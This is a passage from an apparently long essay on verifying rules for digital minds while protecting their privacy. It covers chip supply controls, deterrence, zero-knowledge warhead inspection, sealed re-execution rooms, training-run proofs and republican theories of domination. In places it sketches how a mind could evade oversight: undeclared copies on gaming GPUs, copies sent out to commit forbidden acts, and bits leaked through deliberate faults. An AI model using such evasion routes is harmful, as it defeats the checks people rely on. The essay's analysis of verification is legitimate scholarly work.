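undeclared minds. If the 20.2 million chips were all as fast as an H100 and one million of them were missing, f would be about 95 percent and there would be room for a million minds. To leave room for only 1,000, the verifier would have to account for 99.995 percent. Each time the stock doubles, or a better program halves the computation that a mind needs, the unaccounted share has to halve just to keep the number of possible hidden minds constant.

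### Controlling the factories

The strongest reply is that verifiers do not need to search homes if they control every chip from the time it leaves the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that chips have few suppliers. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced logic chips, three firms make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. If verifiers followed every new chip into a registered facility, the search for hidden hardware would have to succeed only once, when the agreement began.

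The draft treaty would stop production at any factory that inspectors couldn't track. This could probably prevent the growth of a large secret stock of AI chips, but the existing stock would remain. If the controls worked perfectly from today and a tenth of the missing chips that still worked failed each year, about 350,000 of the original million would still work after ten years. If programs for running minds also became 11 percent more efficient each year, those chips could then run about as many minds as the original million could at the start.

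Ordinary electronics are a larger gap. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only specialised AI chips, and leave open whether consumer graphics cards could be used for violations. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming card, performs about 8 × 10¹³ 16-bit operations a second. A dozen of them match Carlsmith's central estimate for one mind. By his low estimate, a single card could run eight minds if their states fitted in its 24 gigabytes of memory. To close this gap, the controls would have to cover games consoles, personal computers and eventually phones.

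Secret factories would also become easier to build if older and simpler chips were good enough. Koopmanschap and Barten expect a factory to remain larger and easier to find than the sites its chips would supply, so the search for sites would fail before the search for factories.

Another form of factory control works even if the verifier doesn't know where a chip is. Baker and colleagues describe chips that refuse to run forbidden work, or that slow down unless they regularly receive a signed licence. A hidden chip would then soon become useless to its owner. To cover digital minds, every new processor that could run one would need these controls, and they would have to resist an owner with unlimited time alone with the chip. Whoever signed the licences could also stop any mind that ran on such chips. Baker and colleagues see this as a risk and suggest requiring several parties to approve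 each enforcement action.

Controlling manufacture can therefore keep large hidden sites rare, but it can offset the spread of small ones only if it also covers general-purpose hardware. Even then, older machines would remain a problem as long as their owners kept them working.

### Deterrence as a substitute for certainty

A verifier that can't find every hidden machine may still deter people from running one. Cryptographers have formalized this idea. They traditionally designed protocols against either semi-honest parties, who follow the protocol but try to learn more from it than they should, or malicious parties, who may do anything. Security against malicious parties usually takes much more computation and communication. *Security Against Covert Adversaries* (Yonatan Aumann and Yehuda Lindell, 2007) proposed an adversary between the two, who is willing to cheat unless the others are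 likely to notice.

In Aumann and Lindell's model, a protocol has a deterrence factor ε, the minimum probability that honest parties detect an attempt to cheat. The definition uses an imaginary trusted referee. A party that wants to cheat tells the referee, who exposes it with probability ε. If the referee doesn't expose it, the cheater sees the other party's secrets and chooses that party's result. A protocol is secure if an adversary can gain no more by cheating in the real exchange than it could in the imaginary one.

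For example, one party prepares ten scrambled copies of a program, and the other opens nine of them at random before using the tenth. A single bad copy escapes inspection only if it is the one left closed, so the deterrence factor ε is 0.9. Raising it to 0.99 would require a hundred copies. Aumann and Lindell argue that 0.9 may be enough for a company that would lose its customers if it were caught cheating.

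Whether it is enough depends on what the cheater stands to gain and lose. If undetected cheating is worth G and detection costs L, the expected value of cheating is

(1 − ε)G − εL

which is positive when ε is less than G/(G + L). Suppose a host would gain 10 from running a forbidden copy for a year and would lose 90 if inspectors found it. Cheating pays only if the chance of detection is below 10 percent. With a 20 percent chance, the expected value is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 90 = −10, so a rational host would not cheat, even though the verifier would miss four out of five violations.

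If the hidden copy runs on one chip in a home and the chance of detection is 1 percent, the expected value of cheating is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 90 = 9. The penalty would have to exceed 990, or 99 times the gain, for cheating to have a negative expected value. A copy that runs for longer is more likely to be caught, because a 1 percent chance each year adds up to 18 percent over 20 years, but that doesn't help the verifier if the harm takes an afternoon.

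The analogy with cryptography has a weakness. Aumann and Lindell can prove a value for ε because cheating in their setting affects messages that the honest party receives and checks. An undeclared machine sends the verifier nothing, so ε can only be estimated, by judging how likely informants or electricity bills are to reveal a machine hidden in, say, a garage. Deterrence also depends on the cheater's own belief about ε, which may differ from the true value. Baker and colleagues raise the possibility of publishing some verification methods and keeping others secret, so that a violator has to worry about both.

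### Who bears the penalty

The calculation assumes that whoever decides to cheat will suffer the penalty. This assumption fits a company or a state, which has money, a reputation and a future to lose. It also fits a person who hosts minds and is cruel to them as a hobby, because that person can go to prison. It may fit a mind that copies itself much less well.

Suppose the declared mind sends out a copy, the copy does something forbidden that benefits them both, and the law punishes only the copy. The declared mind's penalty is then wL, where w is how much it cares about the copy's losses compared with its own. If the gain G is 10, the loss L is 90 and the chance of detection ε is 0.2, cheating has an expected value of 8 − 18 = −10 for a mind that cares equally about both (w = 1). If w is 0.1, the expected value is 8 − 1.8 = 6.2. If w is zero, the expected value is positive unless detection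 is certain.

On Parfit's account, w should be high before the split and fall as the copies grow apart. A mind deciding whether to keep sheltering a copy that left ten years ago may feel about it as it would about a distant relative.

The copy itself is even harder to deter, because it would never have existed without the violation. If the penalty is deletion, the copy may reason that a short life was better than none, so it lost nothing by the violation. To deter it, the law would have to threaten something worse than never having lived. That would mean making a digital mind suffer, and a rule meant to prevent suffering can hardly rely on that threat.

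In some cases nobody bears the penalty. A mind might arrange for every copy to be deleted once the forbidden run is over, or its host might live in a country that won't cooperate. A mind might also value the forbidden act more than its own survival. No realistic L deters violators like these, and only a high chance of stopping the run in time would help.

The law could hold the declared mind liable for its copies' conduct. The rule proposed earlier, which groups all descendants of a committed state until one registers separately, identifies who should pay. Each declared mind or its host could also deposit a bond, which it would lose if an undeclared descendant turned up. This would give the mind a reason not to create hidden copies and to report any it knew about. But a thief who ran a stolen copy could cost an innocent mind its bond, so the law would have to let the mind show that it had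 no part in the theft. Proving that negative may be as hard as proving that no hidden machine exists.

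## Physical checks that reveal only the verdict

Once a verifier has found a mind's machines, it has to examine them. Most methods attach an instrument to the hardware, such as a meter on the power cable or a tap on the network. A proof that hides the mind's thoughts does little good if the instruments record them. Nuclear inspectors face a similar conflict. They need to know that an object is a real warhead, but its owner won't let them see how it is built.

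The definition of zero knowledge extends to physical measurements. A proof is zero-knowledge if someone who never spoke to the prover could have written the transcript. A measurement is zero-knowledge if someone who knows only the verdict and what the two sides agreed in public could have made up readings with the same probability distribution as the real ones.

Memory challenges come close to meeting this definition, because the verifier chose the filler that makes up the right answers and could have written them down itself. A second-by-second record of a mind's power draw does not meet it, because nobody could make up the right record without knowing when the mind was busy. A daily energy total shows roughly how hard the mind worked, unless the machine runs at full capacity all day, which makes the total predictable.

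### Comparing warheads without looking inside

The older approach to verifying warheads is an information barrier, a sealed device that measures the warhead and shows only a green or red light. *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol*, by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, argues that these barriers complicate inspections and are difficult to certify. The host might rig the electronics to show green, and the inspector might rig them to record the measurements. Their 2014 paper, *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification*, proposes never recording the secret.

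Their method takes a kind of X-ray image with neutrons. The detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny superheated droplets, and a fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble. The bubbles stay in the gel, so counts from separate exposures add up without any electronics. Let N be the number of bubbles a detector would show if nothing stood between it and the neutron source. Suppose N is 1,200, and that at one position a genuine warhead lets through enough neutrons to make 700 bubbles. Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, describe an inspection that would run as follows:

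1. The inspector designates a reference warhead that she believes is genuine, for example by picking one from a deployed missile.
2. The host, working alone, preloads a set of detectors for each item with the complement of a genuine warhead's image. At the example position, that means 1,200 − 700 = 500 bubbles.
3. The inspector chooses the angle and the neutron energy, and decides at random which preloaded set goes behind which item, including the reference.
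4. The host irradiates the items while both sides monitor the source with their own instruments.
5. Both sides count the bubbles. A genuine warhead adds 700 to the 500 already there, so this detector shows about 1,200, as does every other.

The finished image is uniform, so it contains no trace of the warhead's shape. The random noise must not contain one either. Neutron counts follow a Poisson distribution, whose variance equals its mean. If the host could put exactly 500 bubbles in the detector, the total would vary only as much as a count of 700 does, and an inspector who measured the variation over many tests could work out the 700. But the host makes the preload with neutrons, so that count varies too. The sum of two independent Poisson counts is itself a Poisson count:

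Poisson(N − n) + Poisson(n) = Poisson(N)

Neither the mean nor the variance depends on n, the number of bubbles that the warhead's own image contributes. Without measuring the warhead, the inspector could have drawn the same numbers from a Poisson distribution with mean 1,200, so she learns only that the item passed.

A host with a fake warhead could preload one set of detectors with the complement of the fake. The inspector's random choice is the defence against this. If there is one reference and one item to test, she puts the fake's detectors behind the wrong item half the time, and both images come out uneven. Glaser and Goldston (2015) give the inspector 50 percent confidence after one round and 95 percent after five. With n items in total, the host's best plan is to fake all of them except the reference, which leaves one chance in n that the assignment works out. If β is the chance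 that a mismatch goes unnoticed, the host escapes with probability at most

1/n + (1 − 1/n)β

which is 0.19 for ten items and β = 0.1. Repeating the test lowers it further.

An uneven image reveals something about the design, so the protocol protects only an honest host. Philippe and colleagues see this risk of exposure as a further deterrent to cheating. The protocol also assumes an honest inspector, who counts bubbles and measures nothing else. If she could measure how radioactive the neutrons had made the detectors, for example, she might learn the preload.

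### The 2016 demonstration

The 2016 experiment used two-inch cubes of aluminium and steel in place of a warhead. The researchers hid them under an aluminium hood and placed seven detectors behind them, about 110 centimetres from a source of 14-MeV neutrons. Each scenario had ten exposures, which together would have produced 1,191 bubbles in a detector with nothing in the way. The table gives the probability that a genuine item would produce readings at least as uneven as those observed.

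| Item under the hood | Probability for a genuine item |
|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 0.474 |
| Cubes swapped from left to right | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube added | Below 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube removed | 3 × 10⁻¹⁶ |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 0.013 |

The method clearly detected the three larger changes. It would have missed the aluminium cube if the two sides had agreed to reject only items with a probability below 0.01. The researchers recommend a stricter test or repeated measurements for small changes. They tested one angle and one neutron energy, and did not test nuclear material.

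The host calculates the preload from its own images of the warhead, so any random error in those images carries into every preload based on them. Over many inspections, this error could reveal information about the warhead. The host can make the error as small as it likes by taking more images.

Some experts doubt that so much secrecy is necessary. One, quoted in an American Physical Society article also called *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, thinks it would be easier for both sides to develop a relatively simple inspection system together. The article also reports little progress on the method, and little need for progress, in the period after 2014, when no pending treaty required it. A later paper, *Homomorphic inference of deep neural networks for zero-knowledge verification of nuclear warheads*, describes the best protocol as "not entirely formulated" after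 decades of research.

Other physicists have tried giving up a little secrecy. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* reports an experiment in which neutrons pass through both the object and a filter whose composition the inspector doesn't know. She can infer the combined mass and isotopes of the two, which gives her upper limits for the object alone. With one or two kilograms of weapons-grade plutonium in the filter, the limits are too high to be useful. This doesn't meet the simulation definition, because someone who knew only the verdict could not have produced the combined figures.

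### What a reference object can do for a mind

*Physical zero-knowledge proofs of physical properties* (Fisch, Freund and Naor, 2014) examines which other physical facts people can prove in this way. Its examples include proving that two DNA profiles match or differ, and that two objects have the same design. A follow-up, *Secure Physical Computation Using Disposable Circuits*, notes that the earlier paper gave a framework for analysing such protocols but no general theory of how to prove arbitrary physical properties.

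The parts of a digital mind's machine that stay the same could be checked against a reference. An inspector might want to confirm that a chip matches one she has already examined, without learning the manufacturer's design. The 2016 apparatus would be far too coarse for this, since it distinguished two-inch cubes and a chip's transistors are about a million times smaller. The mind's state is harder to check because it has no reference. It changes every moment, and a rule such as a limit on distress permits an enormous number of states.

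Preloading could also hide a mind's power draw. The host could connect a heater that uses whatever power the mind doesn't, so that the meter always reads 1,000 watts and reveals nothing about the mind's activity. However, the readings would be useless for accounting, because the "heater" could be a second computer running a second mind. A nuclear inspector catches this kind of substitution by switching preloads between the test item and a genuine one, but a verifier has no genuine mind to use for the switch. The filler work described earlier avoids this problem because the verifier can check the filler's results.

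### A sealed room with three sets of machines

Cankaya would have at least three small clusters of computers repeat a sample of the host's recorded work in a sealed room and release a verdict only if they agree. One cluster would be trusted by the host, one by the verifier, and one would come from a third party. They would use different hardware, software and suppliers, so that a single flaw is unlikely to affect all of them.

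The verifier sends in its requests through a one-way fibre. The host's equipment converts the outgoing verdict from light into an electrical signal and back, which removes anything hidden in the light itself, and sends it on at a batched or random time. The verifier's device gets a copy so it can confirm that the host hasn't changed the verdict.

Repeating AI work takes fast chips that neither side can fully vet. Cankaya would put them under the control of a small, simple computer that gives them the declared inputs but withholds the declared output, so a sabotaged chip can't just return the answer the host claimed.

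The room is built to release only a verdict, but repeated verdicts can reveal more. A dishonest machine can leak one bit by failing on purpose, because both sides notice when no result comes out. The toy mind's distress is a number from 0 to 99, so seven bits could reveal it. Cankaya proposes that the two sides agree on a normal rate of faults and investigate anything above it.

Honest verdicts can leak as much if the verifier can choose the questions. Seven yes-or-no questions, beginning with "Is it below 50?", would also identify the toy mind's distress level. Cankaya sees it as an advantage that the room can run any screening program and recheck old records with better software, since a cheater then can't predict what future checks will look for. But a record of the mind's thoughts would have to stay in storage, where it could be used to answer questions that nobody had thought of when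 the record was made. To reveal only whether the mind obeyed the rule, the two sides would have to fix the rule and the number of checks in advance.

Errors threaten privacy too. A mismatch may come from cheating, faulty software or a cosmic ray, and Cankaya expects the two sides to agree on increasing levels of disclosure until they find the cause. Studies of large data centres suggest that chips silently corrupt a result about once every 10,000 to 100,000 chip-hours, so a mind on ten chips would have roughly one to nine such errors a year. Any that fell within a checked period could lead to an investigation of an innocent mind's thoughts.

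The scheme depends on guarding the site. Monitors would record who enters the data centre and which devices they touch. The verifier's sensors would listen for suspicious radio or sound signals and send out only an alarm. Cankaya suggests cameras, sensors or vetted guards of diverse backgrounds. He thinks leaks need stricter control in the room that holds the verifier's machines than in the rest of the data centre, because those machines handle the host's secrets. The room could be as small as three server racks, which makes stricter control more practical.

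### Proofs checked against the wires

Cankaya would replace the room with zero-knowledge proofs if they took little enough computation. *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) presents a design for proving the first and largest stage of training a conventional language model. AI chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers. Earlier proof systems converted the model to exact arithmetic, so they proved a slightly different computation from the one the chips had performed. The new design addresses this old objection by building the chips' rounding rules into the proof.

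Before training, the developer publishes a single hash that commits it to the training procedure, the data and the starting weights. During training it publishes hashes of intermediate results, while a device on the cables hashes the messages between servers. The auditor later picks a random training step and random entries in its tables of numbers. The developer repeats the step on its own chips and proves, without revealing the numbers, that they match the published hashes, that the arithmetic on the chosen entries is correct, and that values sent between servers appear in the right place in the recorded messages.

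The device on the cables is essential because the developer makes all the other commitments itself. Without it, the developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a training run that never happened. The device also helps the auditor detect undeclared steps. Training spread over many servers sends messages at every step, so the auditor can compare the number of messages with the number of steps declared.

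Checking 4,605 random entries has about a 10⁻²⁰ chance of missing an error that affects 1 percent of a table. Sampling the steps gives much weaker assurance because, like the guarantee processor's spot checks, it would expose widespread cheating but would probably miss a single false step. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues call their assurance "detection-grade" for this reason.

They estimate the costs for a model the size of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, with a training budget of $100 million.

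| Item | Estimated cost |
|---|---|
| Making the chips' results exactly repeatable | $1.6–8.2 million |
| Hashing intermediate results during training | $0.5–1.5 million |
| Proofs for the auditor's checks | About $326,000 |
| Total | About 2 to 10 percent of the budget |

Their total is about 100,000 times lower than an earlier estimate by Baker and colleagues, mainly because the proof checks samples instead of repeating all the work. The cost of repeatability was measured on a much smaller model running on eight chips, and the proving costs are calculations not yet tested.

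They expect a deployable proof of concept in about 36 months, compared with six to ten years for equivalent custom chips. This timeline depends on progress with 13 open problems, three of which they consider critical. One is to make a central part of the training calculation repeatable with less than 5 percent overhead, down from the current 23 to 82 percent. Another is to establish which transmitted bytes belong to which table of numbers, which the standard communication software doesn't document. The riskiest is to prove that backpropagation, the calculation that works out how to adjust a model's weights, was done correctly. Nobody has done this in zero knowledge for a full language model using the chips' native arithmetic, and a fundamental obstacle would force them to redesign the protocol.

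The auditor would still learn the published hashes, the length of the run, the model's approximate size and which entries it had checked. The definition allows this because the two sides agree in advance to make these facts public. The device on the cables uses a secret key to compute its hashes, so an auditor who guesses a likely message can't confirm the guess. A mind would need the same protection, because a message containing only "well" or "unwell" is easy to guess. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues claim privacy for proofs made one after another, but not for many proofs running at once.

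### Sites, guards and what the inspector learns

| | Warhead comparison | Sealed room | Proofs checked against the wires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical site | A reference warhead kept under secure custody and a monitored neutron source | Taps on the data centre's outgoing cables and an isolated room inside it | An auditor's device on every link between servers, or network cards with attested software |
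| Who guards it | Both sides, under custody rules they agree beforehand | Cameras, sensors and possibly guards of diverse backgrounds | Not settled, though the device should show signs of tampering |
| What the inspector learns from a pass | The number of items and the agreed settings | Hashes, when they arrived, and any labels the host adds | Hashes, the run's length and approximate scale, and the entries checked |
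| What the inspector learns from a failure | An uneven image that exposes part of the design | Which data looked suspicious, and whatever an investigation discloses | That the proof failed |

If the auditor used attested network cards, it would not need its own device on the cables, but the evidence would be weaker against someone who could compromise the cards' software or supply chain.

### A mind that never stops thinking

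A training run has a fixed data set, a planned length and an end, after which the auditor can choose what to check, whereas a mind receives new inputs all the time and may never stop. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues sketch a version with short windows that would suit a mind better. Before each window, the verifier commits to a random number. The mind commits to its states as it thinks, and a signed record fixes those commitments when the window closes. The verifier reveals the number only after that, and the number determines which moments to check. The mind has to prove those moments by a deadline, and a missing proof counts as a failure, so the mind can't ask for easier moments.

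With hour-long windows, the mind could delete the detailed record of its thoughts every hour, a large improvement on keeping it available indefinitely. But the verifier would still check only a sample. If it picked 100 of the 3,600 seconds, it would miss a forbidden minute about 18 percent of the time and a single forbidden second 97 percent of the time. The researchers also caution that their security bound for whole runs doesn't automatically apply to windows.

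Proving every moment of computation would close this gap but would be very slow. By one estimate, a proof of one full training step would take 25 minutes on 16,384 chips, while an ordinary step takes about a second. Proving everything would therefore take about 1,500 times as long as the computation itself, even though each proof checks only a sample of the arithmetic. A digital mind that doesn't learn by backpropagation might not have to prove that part, but its proofs would still have to cover all its other operations.

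Repeating the computation raises a moral problem that doesn't arise with ordinary AI training. If three clusters in a sealed room repeat an hour of a mind's thinking, then on Bostrom and Shulman's view the mind's experience of that hour happens three more times, so an audit that looks for suffering would repeat any suffering it found. The repeated runs also belong to U, the set of runs subject to the rule, so the verifier would have to account for them and make sure no copy remained in the room. In the June 2026 design, the developer's own chips repeat the chosen step. A mind could avoid this repetition by saving its intermediate results until the window closed, but that would take a lot of storage.

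Like the taps described earlier, the device on the cables would record little from a mind that fits on a single server, and counting messages would not reveal a second mind on the same server. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues list a witness inside the server among their open problems. They suggest that it might be a protected program on the AI chip, which would again require the verifier to trust the chip's manufacturer.

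## Does zero knowledge collapse into physical control?

To check a digital mind's declaration, a verifier needs meters on its power supply, taps on its cables, guards at its doors or a sealed room on its site. Somebody then has a great deal of power over the mind, and keeping its thoughts secret may do it little good. The collapse argument spells out this suspicion in five premises:

1. A compliance proof covers one run.
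2. The rule covers all runs.
3. Only physical evidence can show that there were no other runs.
4. To get enough of this evidence, someone must control or inspect every place where the mind could run.
5. Whoever can do that can learn the mind's thoughts or stop the mind.

The conclusion is that the proof protects nothing that control has not already taken.

This doesn't follow from the premises as they stand. Zero knowledge is meant to keep a mind's thoughts secret, so control makes it pointless only if control brings knowledge of those thoughts. The fifth premise guarantees either knowledge or the power to stop the mind, and someone who can only stop the mind has not learned its thoughts. A defender of the argument would have to add that secrecy is worth little to a mind whose existence depends on the party it keeps secrets from.

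### Rules that one run can satisfy

The first premise is true of any proof about a single run, but whether the second is true depends on the rule. Suppose a digital mind works as a judge, and the law requires every judgment to follow from the evidence by an approved procedure. The losing party needs to know only that some run of the procedure leads from this evidence to this judgment, and a compliance proof establishes that. The judgment is no less justified if the judge also thought about the case on another machine. Nobody has to search for other machines, provided the procedure fixes its random choices in advance so that the judge can't run it repeatedly and publish the result it likes best.

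Rules against suffering, copying and the abuse of inner beings concern every run. A defender of privacy might dispute the third premise for these rules, because minds can testify. Bostrom and Shulman expect people will eventually be able to inspect the motives of AIs. If so, a mind could prove in zero knowledge that its committed state passes a test of honesty, then declare that it has no copies.

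No reliable test of this kind exists yet, and an honest mind can be mistaken. *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* (Bradley and Saad, 2025) describes Emma, an imaginary brain emulation whose makers erase her memories and often deceive her into thinking she has escaped into the real world. Emma could honestly answer every question about where she was running and be wrong each time. A host can also copy a paused mind without the mind noticing. Honest testimony could therefore cover copies that a mind made and remembers, but not copies that others made of it.

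### How much control the evidence requires

The fourth premise is too strong. A verifier who can tolerate some undeclared work needs only an upper limit on it, such as receipts and energy meters provide. Cankaya wants a treaty between rival states to ensure that inspectors would very probably catch any evasion large enough to matter. How much evasion matters depends on the rule. A few dozen undeclared minds are tolerable under a law that limits a country to a million minds, but not under a law that bans torturing any mind.

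Deterrence also reduces the need for inspection. A covert adversary cheats only if others are unlikely to notice, and one detection is enough to expose it, so the verifier doesn't have to catch every attempt. Cankaya adds that a state could build a replica of the verification system, rehearse its attacks there in secret, then use only those that worked reliably. It would still have to get past every layer of defence at once.

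Deterrence works only if somebody can punish the cheater. If the penalty is deletion, whoever imposes it can stop the mind. A verifier that relies on deterrence inspects fewer places and learns less, but it needs just as much power over the minds it finds.

The premise still holds in a weaker form. A verifier must inspect enough places to keep violations below what the rule tolerates. If the rule tolerates no violations and no penalty deters the violator, the original premise is true. Even then, controlling every known site would not be enough, because a chip can run in an ordinary home.

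### Reading a mind and switching it off

The fifth premise combines the host's ability to read a mind with its ability to stop one, but these depend on different physical facts. An enclave can keep the host from reading a mind, but the host can still stop it by cutting the machine's power, which encryption can't prevent.

The verifier is usually a different party from the host, and what it learns depends on the method. A verifier that also owns the machine learns everything if the machine has no enclave. A verifier could also learn everything through monitoring software on the chip, if whoever approves that software let it release more than a certificate.

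With memory challenges and a daily energy reading, the verifier learns little more than totals, which may leave room for another mind.

Nobody has yet shown that a verifier can check everything a working machine did while learning only whether it complied. Proofs checked against network traffic come closest, but they disclose some totals and miss most of what happens inside a single server. The evidence therefore suggests that a well-designed verifier would learn the verdict and some totals but not the mind's thoughts, and that the host could still shut the machine down.

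A host that can switch a mind off could also learn its thoughts, by threatening to switch it off unless it hands over its trace. Compliance proofs make this threat more effective, because the host can check the trace against the commitment the mind published. Without a commitment, the mind could invent a harmless trace and the host might not be able to tell.

The mind has a partial defence, because each commitment includes a random value. Once the verifier has accepted a proof, the mind can delete the trace and the random values for its past states. After that, it can't show that any account of those states is genuine. It has to keep the random value for its current state, because the next proof starts there. The host may also refuse to believe that the mind deleted anything, since a claim of deletion is another claim that no copy exists.

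### Whether an unused key costs any privacy

Philosophers of privacy disagree about whether a tenant loses any privacy when her landlord has a key to her flat but never enters. On the control theory, a person has privacy about a fact if she controls whether others know it. On the access theory, she loses privacy only when somebody actually gets the information.

*A Defense of Privacy as Control* (Menges, 2020) discusses a case that Kevin Macnish raised against the control theory of privacy. A man leaves his diary in a coffee shop, returns half an hour later and finds it in the hands of a stranger, who truthfully says she hasn't opened it. He lost control of the diary, yet his privacy seems intact. Menges defends the control theory by redefining control. Roughly, a person has control if any information about him that reaches others does so because of him, in the right way. On this definition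 the man lost no privacy, because nothing in the unread diary reached anyone.

Mainz (2021), in *An Indirect Argument for the Access Theory of Privacy*, distinguishes three kinds of control. A person has negative control over information if nobody tries to get it or those who try fail, and she doesn't voluntarily let them have it. She has positive control if she can share the information when she wants to. She has republican control if others could not get it even if they tried. Mainz argues that negative control avoids the diary case and the other standard counterexamples. But a person loses negative control only when somebody gains access, so this version of the control theory amounts to the access theory. Mainz rejects Menges's version of the control theory for separate reasons.

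A tenant whose landlord could walk in but doesn't has negative control but not republican control. A mind running on ordinary hardware with an honest host is in the same position. A mind with a monitored output channel may also lack positive control, since a cap on its output limits how much of itself it can share.

Cryptographic zero knowledge gives a mind something close to republican control against the verifier, because a verifier with limited computing power can't learn the thoughts from the proof even if it tries. Physical methods often give a weaker guarantee, since they may depend on honest inspectors or reliable guards.

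### Power that nobody uses

Mainz took the term "republican" from a tradition in political philosophy that understands freedom as having no master. Philip Pettit is its best-known contemporary defender. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) defines interference in a choice as removing an option, replacing it (for example by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do one of these things. An agent dominates someone's choice if it can interfere more or less at will, even if it never does. An employee whose boss lets her make political remarks but could fire her for them has permission to speak, but she is not free in Pettit's sense.

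An earlier lecture, Pettit's (2009) *The Open-Doors Model of Freedom*, gives a reason to think that permission is not enough for freedom. Pettit imagines a doorkeeper who decides which doors a person may use. If a friendly doorkeeper were enough to make her free, she could free herself by flattering him, which Pettit considers absurd. Flattery may make her life easier, but the doorkeeper still decides which doors she may use.

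Pettit objects most to such power over the basic liberties, the choices that people in a given society need to flourish. People are secure enough in these liberties if they can look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. Their protection need not be absolute, because social pressure can sometimes restrain the powerful. But a digital mind can make choices only while it is running, so a host who can switch it off at will has power over all its basic liberties.

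On Pettit's account, an agent can dominate a person without her knowing it, but the agent must know that it has the means to interfere. A cloud company that doesn't realise one of its encrypted programs is a mind might therefore not dominate that mind, even though a routine shutdown could end its life.

Pettit's list of ways to interfere does not include reading someone's thoughts, although it would include a threat to publish them. But Roberts (2015) argues in *A republican account of the value of privacy* that a loss of privacy can subject a person to dominating power even if she never learns of it and nobody acts on it. Schneier reports in *Helen Nissenbaum on Regulating Data Collection and Use* that Nissenbaum, a privacy scholar, similarly locates the problem with mass data collection in the collector's power, whether or not the collector uses it. A host with years of unsealed records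 of a mind would have the same kind of power.

### Four ways to keep a mind

The table applies these accounts to four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Has anyone gained access to private thoughts? | Could someone gain access by trying? | Does someone dominate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A landlord with a key who never enters | No | Yes | Yes, unless the law reliably prevents entry at will |
| A host who can halt a mind but not read it | No | No | Yes |
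| Custody split among rivals | No | Only if enough of them cooperate | Not through the shared key, unless enough of them act together |
| A mind that owns its hardware and admits inspectors | Yes, if they see its thoughts | Yes, if the terms of inspection allow it | Not if the mind can hold the inspectors to terms it helped to set |

If a landlord may enter only after giving notice, and a court would reliably punish him for breaking that rule, he can no longer enter at will. The same law would be harder to enforce against a host that can read a digital mind's memory, because copying the memory leaves no sign in it, whereas a tenant may notice that someone has moved a chair.

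A host running a mind in a perfect enclave could halt the mind but not read it. The mind would keep its privacy from the host on every account above, yet on Pettit's account its situation would be about as bad as it could be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* explains that republicans think a kind master's slaves are better off than a cruel master's, but no freer. The remedy is to reduce either the master's arbitrary power or his subjects' dependence on him. For a hosted mind, penalties for unjustified halts would curb the host's power, and a right to move to another host would reduce the mind's dependence. Yudkowsky's defence of the Sysop relies instead on its being benevolent, like the kind master.

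Niko Kolodny, whom Pettit's 2026 paper answers, thinks the more obvious wrong is inferiority to another person. On his account, a difference in power makes someone inferior only if it shows up in how the parties relate, for example because the stronger one welcomes it or the weaker one submits. Both parties must also be natural persons, so a company that hosted minds could not subordinate them in this sense. Perhaps a person who took no satisfaction in being able to switch them off could not either. Kolodny accepts that being subject to another's power can be objectionable in itself, which seems the more urgent complaint for a mind that somebody could delete tonight.

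Splitting custody keeps any single party from using the key to the mind's sealed state. Suppose any t of n custodians can rebuild the key, and nobody else has it. Then t custodians must conspire to read the state, and n − t + 1 must refuse to block a restart. These two numbers add to n + 1, so making secret reading harder makes obstruction easier. With five custodians and t = 5, all five would have to conspire to read the mind, but any one could prevent it from ever waking. With t = 3, it would take three custodians to read the mind secretly and three to keep it from waking.

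Rival custodians are unlikely to conspire to read a mind, but several might refuse to cooperate at once if relations between them break down. Cankaya extends mixed custody to people, suggesting that a state could require inspectors from diverse backgrounds who watch one another. Bostrom and Shulman describe treaty bots, AIs that rivals build together to enforce an agreement. This approach fails if one side can hide a flaw that the other can't find, so Bostrom and Shulman also suggest that the less skilled side could design the bot and the more skilled side inspect it. If a treaty bot held all the keys, control would again rest with a single custodian.

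Nobody can split the electricity supply in the same way, because the machine is in one building and someone there can unplug it. Several hosts could run the mind in parallel so that no single shutdown would stop it, but each run would be subject to the rule. A dormant backup avoids this, but the mind would lose everything since the last save.

A mind that owns its hardware could admit inspectors and keep the right to end the inspections with notice, knowing that it would then lose its certificate. Pettit illustrates this kind of arrangement with an alcohol cupboard. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's account, Andrea gives Bob the keys and tells him to return them only after 24 hours' notice, however much she pleads. Bob has power over her, but he exercises it on her terms. The inspectors would also exercise their power on the mind's terms, so they would not dominate it, and the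 verifier would know when the evidence stopped.

This works only if inspection is voluntary. If the law requires inspection, the mind can't withdraw, and republicans disagree about what would make the inspectors' power acceptable. On a procedural view, effective rules that everyone knows must control it. On a democratic view, the people subject to the power must control it, directly or indirectly. Strict public rules for inspectors could satisfy the procedural view even if digital minds had no say in them, but the democratic view would require giving minds a share in making the rules. Bradley and Saad's Emma has no political rights, and they count this as a wrong separate from her surveillance and confinement. Consent would not settle the matter, because Bradley and Saad object to relying on consent produced by deception and brainwashing. Giving minds votes creates another problem, since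 someone could mass-produce voters.

The inspector could itself be a digital mind. Bostrom and Shulman imagine an inspector that has full access to a private machine, reports whether it found a crime, and then discards its memories of the visit. Its source code could be public so that everyone could check how it works. People outside would learn only the verdict, but the inspector would learn everything, so on the access theory the inspected mind would lose some privacy, even if only briefly. Checking that no copy of the inspector's memories survived would take the same kind of physical evidence as checking that the inspected mind had no copies.

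### A keeper who turns hostile

Some philosophers, going back at least to William Paley in 1785, object that freedom from domination is just security against interference. If they are right, a mind whose host is very unlikely to interfere with it has little to complain about.

Pettit's 2009 lecture states the difference in terms of probabilities. Let F mean that the keeper is friendly, H that it is hostile and I that it interferes. The overall chance of interference is

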